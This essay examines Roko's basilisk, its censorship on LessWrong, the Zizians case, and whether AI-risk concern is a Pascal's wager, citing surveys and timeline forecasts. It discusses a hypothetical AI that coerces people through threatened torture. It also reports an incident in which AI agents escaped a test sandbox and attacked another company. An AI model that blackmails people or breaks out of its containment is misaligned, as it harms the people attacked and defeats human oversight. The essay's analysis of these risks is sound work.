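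Even a fanatic has a reason to obey the basilisk only if it is the best long shot available, and nobody has shown that it is. She has to consider every other long shot too, because c includes whatever else her money could have achieved. If she is an altruist, those long shots include the charity that wants to simulate brains. If she cares only about her own future, they include Pascal's God, who offers an infinite reward that no finite punishment can match.

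The earlier doubts about incentives make the many-gods objection much stronger. If threatening people would not get an AI more help, the only AIs left to fear are those that torture people for some other purpose, and a donor has far less reason to think they would spare her because she helped.

She may still allow a small chance that Roko was right about incentives. If that chance is one in 1,000, and pA exceeds pB by 10⁻⁷ if he was right but equals it otherwise, the average difference is 10⁻¹⁰. With L at a billion days, helping spares her a tenth of a day of torment on average but takes ten days. The storyteller can reverse this result by lengthening the torment to a trillion days, unless her utility is bounded or her probabilities fall as the punishment grows.

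Neither of those limits will reassure someone who believes, as Roko did, that the chance is about 1 in 500. If no AI is likely to punish helpers, a punishment of 5,000 days, less than fourteen years, is enough to make giving up ten days worthwhile. That person would need a reason to lower their estimate, such as that the AI would have no motive to carry out the threat.

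## Who has acted on the fear of the basilisk?

The donor in these calculations is invented, and the nearest real case is Roko himself. He said he was using his own lottery trick to satisfy the AI, and he later wished he had never learned about the ideas behind the basilisk. There are few reliable reports of anyone else changing their behaviour out of fear. Yudkowsky's reaction had the largest consequences, because he suppressed Roko's argument even though he thought it was wrong.

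### How the ban made the basilisk famous

In his angry reply, which the Alignment Forum reproduces, Yudkowsky said he was banning the post to spare readers "horrible nightmares" and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to blackmail anyone who thought about them in enough detail. He added that Roko had potentially given such AIs more reason to do "extremely evil things". He then deleted the post and its comments and forbade further discussion.

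LessWrong's ban on discussing the basilisk lasted more than five years. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, people often posted silly extrapolations of ideas popular on LessWrong, and other users downvoted almost all of them and moved on. Without the ban, Roko's post might well have been forgotten in the same way.

A few months later, an anonymous editor added the affair to RationalWiki's article about Less Wrong, claiming that the site's members thought knowing about the idea made it more likely to come true. "Yes they really do believe that," the editor added. The editor had inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments. It was a fair guess for an outsider, since people rarely react strongly to an argument they consider harmless. But the users who had rejected Roko's reasoning could not discuss it on Less Wrong, so they had little chance to correct the guess. RationalWiki remained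 the main source on the subject for several years.

In his 2014 Slate article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", David Auerbach wrote that at least some Less Wrong members accepted all the basilisk's premises, which made it "quite literally forbidden knowledge" for them. According to the Alignment Forum, Slate and other outlets that made such claims offered no evidence beyond Less Wrong's moderation. Yudkowsky's deletion of Roko's post is weak evidence of belief, because he says he would have deleted it whether or not he found it plausible.

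He gave that account on Reddit, where he wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He also regretted not making clear that his anger did not mean he agreed. He said he was shocked that someone who thought he had found an idea that would get people tortured had promptly posted it on the public internet.

### Yudkowsky's reasoning about information hazards

An information hazard is information that can harm people by being known or spread. Examples include instructions for building a dangerous weapon and a description that triggers someone's anxiety disorder. Such a description can hurt people even when it is false, so Yudkowsky's worry about nightmares didn't depend on whether any AI would punish anyone.

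He also worried about arguments that resembled Roko's. He thought Roko's version was obviously wrong, but he feared that someone might find a variant that escaped the objections. None of these variants would do anyone any good, so he saw no reason to let people read them. On this view, "its probability of being true was irrelevant".

This is the threshold rule with c set at zero, so any chance of preventing harm justifies deleting the post. But the ban itself did harm, because it drew attention to the idea, as suppression often does (the Streisand effect), and kept the counterarguments from people who had already read the post.

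Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 2,000 people would have read the post if Yudkowsky had ignored it, and that one in 1,000 would have lost sleep over it. The ban could then have protected two people at most. If publicity from the ban brought the idea to a million others, and one in 100,000 of them lost sleep, the publicity harmed ten. A ban meant to protect readers can therefore harm more people than it protects, even if the new readers are much harder to frighten than the old ones.

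Yudkowsky's rule also made it difficult to reassure anyone. He thought experts should never discuss a real information hazard, even to explain why it fails, in case somebody used the explanation to repair it. He published his objections with "some reluctance" and said he was withholding others. This caution may be sensible for a nearly workable weapon design, but a frightened reader needs to see the objections and could easily take the experts' silence as confirmation.

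A basilisk was originally a legendary reptile that could kill with a glance. David Langford first used the word for harmful information in "BLIT", a 1988 story about an image that destroys the minds of people who see it. Yudkowsky recalled that the story's villains spray-paint the image on walls and the good characters try to remove it, and he thought of deleting Roko's post in the same way. The comparison fails because deleting a post from a popular website, unlike scrubbing a wall, sends people looking for copies.

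The Alignment Forum draws the lesson that visible censorship is risky, and it quotes advice that the best response to a hazard is often to act as if it did not exist. It adds that one unusual incident cannot support a strong conclusion. Outsiders don't notice successful suppression, so nearly all the famous cases will be failures.

### How many people were frightened?

The often-repeated story of panic on Less Wrong is based largely on Roko's remark that one person at the Singularity Institute, who wished to remain anonymous, was "severely worried" and had nightmares. We have no reason to think Roko made this up, but it is a secondhand report of one case, from a workplace where people spent their days thinking about dangerous superintelligence. We can't infer from it how common such fear was among ordinary readers.

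Gwern, a longtime Less Wrong user, reported that "Only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously". He found it funny that outsiders described its victims so confidently without knowing any. This is one person's impression, and people who were ashamed of their fear may have kept quiet, particularly while the topic was banned. Still, his remark suggests that some users did take the basilisk seriously. Yudkowsky later said that nobody had "actually been bitten" by it, but his statement is about whether the threat is real and does not rule out that some people suffered from worrying about it.

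Retellings have enlarged the story of this one case. Winey's *Roko Cuckoo!* describes a forum where "users were having actual panic attacks and nightmares". *Uznemirujući misaoni eksperiment oko AI-ja*, in the Croatian newspaper 24sata, describes sleeplessness and deep existential fear among some members. Either claim could be true of somebody, but the record from 2010 doesn't support the panic attacks or a group of sufferers.

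People can also fear the basilisk without obeying it. Someone who loses sleep over it may do nothing about AI, or may avoid the subject altogether. Showing that the threat works would require examples of people who gave money or took jobs because they expected to be punished otherwise, and having nightmares isn't evidence that anyone did.

### A religion without God?

RationalWiki suggests that its article on the basilisk makes more sense if the reader replaces "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer". The anthropologist Beth Singler argued more seriously for the comparison with religion in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018). She treats the basilisk as an example of implicit religion, meaning commitments that take a religious form among people who may not consider themselves religious.

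Singler argues that the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments, and that people who expect the Singularity to be a being with its own aims are thinking religiously. She finds this significant because many people regard AI research as secular, and because the communities she discusses define their pursuit of perfect rationality partly in opposition to religion. Her sources include Yudkowsky's comments, a copy of Roko's deleted post, press and blog criticism, and Reddit threads where users proposed ways to defeat the basilisk.

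These sources are useful for showing how people talked about the idea but less useful for measuring belief, since people who write a long post about slaying the basilisk are unlikely to be typical. Many people who discussed the basilisk also used religious comparisons to reject it, as Roko eventually did when he likened it to Pascal's wager.

An argument isn't false just because it follows a religious pattern. A doctor who tells a smoker to quit is also asking for a sacrifice now to avoid suffering later, and she is right. Whether the basilisk argument fails depends on what we can expect from a future AI.

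### Ziz LaSota and the Zizians

The most serious claims about the basilisk link it to killings. Since 2022, six people have died in violence connected to a group of young computer scientists whom outsiders call the Zizians, after Ziz LaSota, their apparent leader. According to Associated Press' *Competency review ordered for leader of cultlike Zizians group* (2026), one member died during an attack on a California landlord, and the landlord was later killed. Another member's parents died in a shooting in Pennsylvania, and a shootout in Vermont left a border agent and one more member dead. LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

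The New York Times reported in 2025 that LaSota had been preoccupied with the basilisk. It quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her until the end of the universe.

This fear is nearly the reverse of Roko's. His AI is benevolent and punishes people who do too little to save the world, whereas LaSota feared hostile AIs that would punish her for trying. According to the many-gods objection, such opposite threats are equally easy to imagine, and LaSota seems to have found one of them frightening. Obeying that threat would have meant giving up her efforts, and we can't tell from the quoted sentence whether she did.

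Other accounts make stronger claims. A March 2026 version of Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk* said that the thought experiment had "heavily influenced" the group's philosophy and that LaSota believes the basilisk to be real. The blog sentence supports a narrower claim, that LaSota once held a belief about hostile AIs. The technology site Futurism ran a headline about the "Roko’s Basilisk Murder Cult" under its tag *Roko's basilisk*.

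Reporters who list the Zizians' ideas usually give the basilisk a smaller place or leave it out. Longreads' *The Delirious Violent Impossible True Story of the Zizians* (2025), which recommends Evan Ratliff's article in Wired, mentions the basilisk alongside timeless decision theory and "vegan anarchotranshumanism". The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* names veganism, animal rights, gender identity and artificial intelligence. The Nation (2025) describes people who became radical on Discord and internet forums.

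Anna Salamon, the director of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, told the New York Times that the trouble came partly from the belief that AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody. She said people who think this are already partway to the dynamics of a doomsday cult. People can hold this view without believing in the basilisk.

We could say that the basilisk caused a killing only if we knew that the killer believed in the threat and would have acted differently without it. The blog sentence shows that LaSota once believed in a threat of this kind, but it doesn't connect that belief to any death, and prosecutors have not charged her with causing one. An interest in timeless decision theory wouldn't connect them either, since Yudkowsky, who invented the theory, thinks people should ignore acausal blackmail.

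The criminal cases are unlikely to settle the question. LaSota faces a federal charge of possessing guns illegally as a fugitive, and prosecutors can convict her without proving anything about her views on AI. She has pleaded not guilty and could receive up to 15 years in prison (Moise, 2026, *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*). In March 2026 the judge ordered an examination of her competency to stand trial. By 12 November she was set to represent herself (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution*).

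Ngo, a writer openly hostile to the group, reports the latest rulings. According to *Judge denies trans death cult leader's release*, on 17 November the judge approved LaSota's request to represent herself, and on 24 November he refused to release her before trial, finding her a flight risk and a danger. Ngo's earlier report, *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, adds that Maryland suspended its own firearms case against her in August, and that in June prosecutors charged another member, Michelle Zajko, with 15 felonies over the deaths of her parents. In Vermont, Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering the border agent and could face the death penalty.

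### Jokes, manners and insults

Most public uses of the basilisk are nonviolent. The singer Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a 2015 music video. According to The Conversation, she and Elon Musk became a couple after he thought of the same pun in 2018, discovered that she had already used it and wrote to her. A press release for a later Grimes song said that listening to it would make future AI overlords less likely to "delete your offspring".

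People make a similar joke when they say they thank chatbots in case the machines take over. Typing "please" takes almost no effort, so someone who thought reprisal very unlikely could still think it worth doing. This makes politeness a poor test of belief. A person who mentioned reprisal in a survey might be joking, or might have good manners and want a funnier explanation for them. Politeness also would not satisfy Roko's AI, because it does nothing to make that AI arrive sooner.

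By 2026 writers were also using the basilisk to criticise people who worry about AI. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) quotes the commentator Carl Brown, who calls the basilisk an "unhinged" belief while mocking the powers people attribute to a superintelligence. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), a September column by Albert Burneko, applies the basilisk to employees of AI companies. Two Anthropic engineers had written that AI could kill everyone, and one of them put the chance above 10% within a decade.

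Burneko complains that most insiders who issue such warnings go on building the technology, though he acknowledges that one of the two engineers, Jacob Coxon, had resigned. He thinks they want the public to accept AI as inevitable, and that the basilisk relies on the same "basic trick" of persuading people that they cannot refuse. This is a reasonable criticism of the popular version, but Burneko overlooks Roko, who wanted people to refuse. He also gives no reason to think that the engineers fear the basilisk, since a warning that AI may kill everyone, including those who helped build it, does not imply that helping would keep anyone safe.

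Association with the basilisk can still damage a research field. The Alignment Forum cites Peter Hurford's argument that people have a limited number of "weirdness points", so advocating several strange ideas at once makes each harder to take seriously. The Forum suggests that the basilisk may drive conventional computer scientists away from work on controlling AI, while attracting people who like unorthodox ideas.

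## Is concern about AI risk a Pascal's wager?

Critics often compare any concern that AI could cause a catastrophe, not only the basilisk, to Pascal's wager. They may mean that such a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and that people worry about it only because the loss would be so large. They may mean that nobody has a sound basis for estimating how likely it is. Or they may mean that one person's donation or career has almost no chance of preventing it. These are separate objections, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

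### Do worried people think the probability is tiny?

*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, answers the complaint about tiny probabilities by reporting the estimates of people who work on AI safety. While researching a magazine article, the blogger asked them how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next decade. They answered 10%, 20%, 50% and sometimes 99%. Nobody said the chance was one in a sextillion but still worth worrying about because septillions of future lives were at stake. The blogger's own guess is about 1%, roughly the chance that a person has red hair.

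AISafety.info's *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* makes the same reply. Arguments for reducing the risk generally claim that disaster is plausible, so a critic who thinks it is extremely unlikely should explain why, and people can then debate that explanation.

Surveys suggest that many researchers outside the safety field also think the probability is far from tiny. The research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. It emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses in December 2024, and about 10% of the researchers replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Their median estimate was 10%, and their mean 18.3%, for the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

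Of the 1,489 people who answered some version of this question, 51%, or about 760 published researchers, put the chance at 10% or more. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply, but that count would stand even if everyone who ignored the survey thinks the risk is negligible.

The wording of the questions may also affect the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the 2023 round framed its questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the round used four versions of the extinction question, with a median answer of 10% for one and 5% for the rest. The result therefore doesn't depend on a single phrasing, although every version prompted respondents to think about extinction. Portfolio mentions another study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers described their main concern in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk.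 A researcher could name a different concern and still think the risk is 10%.

Two other groups of experts have given estimates more recently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from its panel of AI experts, who considered both slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, assuming business as usual.

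| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 10% |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | May–June 2026 | An AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |
| 272 experts (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*) | Late 2025 | Catastrophe by 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

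These figures measure different outcomes. A single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses, so the last row is little evidence about the risk of extinction. The panel's lowest estimate was 0.08%, for a catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow. Even that probability is too high for a Pascal's wager. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so a 0.08% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 640,000 lives.

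Some researchers at AI companies give higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

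Irving and Nanda spoke in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative. But the interviews show that many worried people are not reasoning from a tiny probability.

Some people do treat AI risk as a Pascal's wager, as Roko did when he argued that 10⁵⁰ future lives could outweigh a one-in-a-billion chance. Critics of such arguments sometimes mean a different small probability, the chance that the future will contain so many people. Citing a high risk of extinction does not answer them, because a high risk makes that future less likely. A better answer is that the eight billion people alive now are reason enough to care about a 10% risk, or even a 0.1% risk.

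### Asteroids and other small risks

Societies also take precautions against risks much smaller than these. Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, gives the example of asteroid defence. The chance that an asteroid large enough to devastate the planet will hit Earth is roughly 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per century. If such an impact killed all eight billion people, the expected loss would be between 800 and 8,000 lives per century. Astronomers still search for dangerous asteroids, and engineers have tested ways to deflect them. Most people are glad of this and do not consider the public spending a Pascal's mugging.

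Aviation takes similar precautions. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, yet airliners have more than one engine, and pilots practise for a failure that most of them will never experience. Lewis suggests that we should not invoke Pascal's mugging for any risk with a probability of at least one in a million. Societies may spend too much on some of these precautions, but that would be an ordinary mistake, which we can find by comparing the costs with the expected benefits.

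The asteroid example shows that a small probability is no reason to ignore a risk. But the asteroid figures rest on much better evidence than estimates of AI risk do, so the example doesn't show that people can estimate the risk from AI.

### Do the estimates have any basis?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are little more than guesses. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but nobody has records of similar cases for extinction caused by AI. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, which people have suggested as comparisons, are almost no help in predicting whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

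A good theory can make up for missing records. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often large ones occur. They have used data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact must be to darken the skies and destroy agriculture worldwide. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and no comparable theory exists for either.

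That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, who specialise in forecasting, spent months trying to persuade each other. These were their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
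| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Few of the participants changed their minds, and we can't tell whom to believe from their records on other questions. A forecaster who never goes below 1%, but otherwise always gives the true probability, would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Her score would still be almost the same as a perfect forecaster's, because such events almost never happen. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

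They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who fear it are more likely to take up forecasting. Agreement among forecasters is weak evidence if they share a bias. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the AI Impacts question. The models estimated the risk at about 10%, but they learned from human writing and may only be repeating it.

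Narayanan and Kapoor think this matters because governments must justify a policy to the people it burdens. Even a 1% chance of losing billions of lives gives an expected loss of tens of millions, which could seem to justify stopping AI development altogether. If the 1% is made up, the policy has no foundation. They see a resemblance to Pascal's wager in the claim that avoiding extinction must always come first because extinction would prevent so many future lives.

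Narayanan and Kapoor say that probability estimates of AI risk have too little support to guide public policy. They do not object in principle to giving unique events a probability, though some replies assume they do. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and does not need an observed frequency.

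Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about policy. She argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful to policymakers. A summary posted with it gives accountability as one reason, since numerical forecasts let us track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this works for milestones, such as scores on a particular test, but they doubt that skill at predicting milestones carries over to predicting extinction.

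Aryeh Englander makes a more damaging reply in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil. He says that uncertainty is a problem for their argument too. They claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, and Englander adds that this should also be true if the risk is high.

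A government can't avoid relying on some view of the risk, because leaving AI companies alone has consequences too. But it may not need a precise estimate. Suppose, with invented costs, that a mild policy would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth and do as much harm as the loss of a million lives. If p is the chance of extinction without the policy, the policy is worthwhile when

p × 0.1 × 8 billion > 1 million, or p > 0.125%.

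A harsh policy would halve the chance of extinction but do as much harm as the loss of 100 million lives, perhaps by delaying new medicines. It is worthwhile only if p, the chance of extinction without the policy, is above 2.5%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% supports the mild policy but not the harsh one, while the AI experts' median of 3% supports both. That the estimates are unreliable is therefore a much better objection to stopping AI development than to funding safety research or inspecting AI companies.

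Researchers have also learned a little about loss of control since 2024. In July 2026, according to SMARTmania, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. An outside investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. We can't calculate a probability of extinction from one incident, but it is direct evidence that AI systems can break out of limits people set for them, so forecasters no longer rely on speculation alone.

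### Can one person make a difference?

Even a well-founded estimate of the risk would not show that a donation helps. A reader who works in AI safety raised this point in a comment on the Thing of Things post, suggesting that the best version of the Pascal's mugging charge is that a typical person can hardly influence the risk, however large it is.

Suppose God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger says he will make it land heads if you give him your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but this is no reason to pay him, because he almost certainly can't influence the coin. A demand can be a Pascal's mugging even when catastrophe is likely, because the relevant probability is the chance that paying will prevent the catastrophe.

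To see how these probabilities differ, suppose a safety research programme costs $100 million. A donor who gives $1,000 pays for one hundred-thousandth of it, and we can credit her with the same fraction of whatever it achieves. The table shows three possibilities.

| Chance of extinction without the programme | Chance with the programme | Chance that $1,000 prevents extinction | Expected lives saved |
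|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 9.9% | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 1 in 100 million | 80 |

Her donation is useless in the first row, where extinction is most likely. It does equal good in the other two rows, though extinction is fifty times as likely in one as in the other. A researcher whose career makes up a thousandth of a successful programme has a one in a million chance of preventing extinction, which saves 8,000 lives in expectation.

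Some people would not devote a career to such a small chance of making a difference. One critic thought that almost no one in the field reduces the risk by more than about 50 in a million (one in 20,000), and considered even that too Pascalian. Others answered that most people think it normal to enter a lottery at those odds if the prize is good enough. Much depends on how much of their life a person commits. Voting also has a tiny chance of changing the result, but it takes only an hour.

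The donor's chance of preventing extinction, one in 100 million, is far below Lewis's suggested limit of one in a million, but her contribution adds to other people's. If 100,000 donors each give $1,000, together they reduce the chance of extinction by one in 1,000. By contrast, a mugger is no more likely to have magical powers if 100,000 people hand him their wallets. Anyone who dismisses the donation because its effect is tiny should also dismiss a single bridge inspection.

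This defence works only if the programme as a whole has a reasonable chance of success. I made up the figure of 0.1 percentage points. If the true figure were one in a trillion, the argument would fail even with more donors.

The programme might also do harm, for instance by helping companies build powerful AI sooner. Suppose it has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it then lowers the risk by 0.02 points, and each $1,000 saves 16 lives in expectation, compared with none at even odds. Asteroid defence has less of this problem because telescopes are unlikely to cause impacts. The difficulty resembles the many-gods objection, but people can look for evidence of whether a kind of research has made AI more capable, whereas they can't find out what an imaginary AI would punish.

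### Chappell's minimal argument

Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, tries to justify concern about AI without relying on a high estimate of the risk. His argument has four premises:

1. It is only a matter of time before humanity builds a superintelligence, and there is at least a 1% chance that this happens within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards.
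3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, humanity could gradually lose its power.
4. We should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment. A 1% chance of building such a technology within a decade is enough to make the risk credible.

He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent research and precautions. His 1% is the chance of superintelligence, so the chance of catastrophe may be much lower. If a superintelligence had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction would be 0.1%, and the expected loss would be 8 million lives. If it had a one in 100 chance, the expected loss would be 800,000 lives. Either loss is large enough to justify substantial research, if the research helps.

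A commenter called fergusq rejected the first premise, arguing that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1% unless we have evidence to the contrary. In fergusq's view, progress in language models is not such evidence, because the models lack abilities that a general intelligence would need, such as noticing what they cannot do and learning it efficiently. Fergusq also pointed out that Ada Lovelace warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas about Charles Babbage's planned computer, and that the first general-purpose digital computer did not appear until 1945.

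Chappell replied that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade of surprising progress than in an average one. Lovelace's contemporaries could have been 99% sure that progress would soon stall and still have allowed a 1% chance that it would not. This is a good answer, because fergusq needs to be more than 99% sure that current methods are a dead end. Another commenter, David Mathers, added that people should allow for being wrong when informed experts disagree with them. He tried starting with a 25% chance of human-level AI within a century, which averages 2.5% per decade. Cutting that to a fifth for the coming decade left 0.5%, which he still thought worth worrying about, though he admitted that the 25% might be far too high.

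Yarrow Bouchard objected that nobody can test such claims. Suppose one person gives superintelligence a 2% chance of arriving within a decade and another gives it 0.002%. If ten years pass without it, the odds in favour of the lower estimate rise by a factor of only 0.99998/0.98, or about 1.02, which is hardly evidence against the 2% estimate. Bouchard also asked whether we should give Hinduism more than a 1% chance of being true, since far more professors believe in it than in imminent superintelligence. Mathers replied that superintelligence, unlike supernatural claims, doesn't conflict with a scientific view of the world, and that several of the world's leading companies are trying to build it. His reply deals with the comparison to religion, but Bouchard is right that the choice between 2% and 0.002% will depend on judgement.

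Another commenter guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is 10⁻⁷. At a constant rate, that is about 10⁻⁶ per century, the top of Lewis's range for asteroids. The commenter still favoured some research and precautions but did not consider them urgent.

The hardest objection for Chappell comes from fergusq, who would make it even if the chance of superintelligence were 1%. Companies, universities and governments already pay for safety research, fergusq said, and nobody can make a technology safe before it exists. Chappell replied that he didn't know enough about the research to comment. Whether fergusq is right depends largely on whether a future superintelligence will resemble today's systems. If it does, researchers can already study early versions of the problem. Otherwise, much of their work may be wasted. Mathers thinks society should spend something on the risk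 but gives his own money to animal welfare.

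## What should you do if your AI timeline may be wrong?

People who agree that AI could be dangerous still have to decide how soon to prepare for it. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of ability, and anyone's timeline may be wrong by years. People often argue that this hardly matters, because preparing too early wastes only a little effort, while being unprepared when advanced AI arrives would do great harm.

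The TIME essay *The Philosophical Bet We All Need to Make* (2025) presents preparing for AI as a modern Pascal's wager. If we prepare for AI to transform work and education and it doesn't, we will still have taught people digital skills, tried out a basic income and rethought some old institutions. If it does and we haven't prepared, we risk mass unemployment and social disruption. The essay concludes that we "must bet that transformation will happen".

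The argument doesn't fully support that conclusion. A homeowner who buys fire insurance is hedging, which means limiting her loss if her main expectation turns out wrong. She still expects her house not to burn down, and she keeps paying her mortgage. The essay also gives no probability that AI will transform society soon. It doesn't need one for most of the preparations it lists, because they would be useful anyway and so require little sacrifice. Other preparations require a lot of sacrifice, and whether they are worthwhile depends on how likely early AI is.

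### How far apart are the forecasts?

Some of the shortest AI timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, who also wrote about commitment races. In 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research within a few years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced on 10 November that they all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

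They assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. They also rely on METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, which estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to. METR thought AI itself might account for 80% of the acceleration, but would not have been surprised by an overall speed anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. The group published quickly because it considered the subject urgent, and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

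Others put the date much later. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord forecasts when "transformative" AI will arrive. He means AI that would double the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives its panel's forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI). People define AGI in many ways, and the institute defines it as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

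| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus | July | "First general AI system" | Median October 2032 |
| Ord | March | Transformative AI | Median 2038, with an 80% chance that it takes between 3 and 100 years |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100 and, if so, median 2050 |

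The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Under the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. Multiplying by the 80% chance of AGI before 2100 gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters gave a slightly earlier median of 2047.

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 exists because the forecasts use different milestones. An AI could replace a company's researchers before it could outperform good lawyers and accountants, and a panel of experts might take years to agree that it had outperformed them. But people also disagree about the same milestone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Inc. Russia reported in late November that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability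 of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

Forecasters are also less sure than a single year suggests. When Ord wrote in March, Kokotajlo thought the most likely year for an AI as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual work was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord thinks a sensible official who heard all this would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when it would happen, and he considers that a better summary than "four years".

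### How have the forecasts moved?

Over five years, Metaculus users went from expecting AGI in about 50 years to expecting it in about five. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), a Less Wrong post, tracked individuals who had made at least two forecasts. Most of them shortened their timelines in 2023 and 2024 and lengthened them in 2025. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 shortened it. The comparison is rough, because the forecasters defined AGI differently and some of their ranges were guessed for the post.

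Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, for example, had a median of 2031 for AI that matches top experts in April 2025, and 2035 by that November. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved it about a year and a half closer. One reason was a faster growth estimate for METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete, counted by the time a skilled person would need. Kokotajlo had thought that this length doubled every 5.5 months, and now thought it doubled every four. Over two years, the old rate makes the tasks about 21 times as long, and the new one makes them 64 times as long. A small revision to a growth rate can therefore move a forecast by years.

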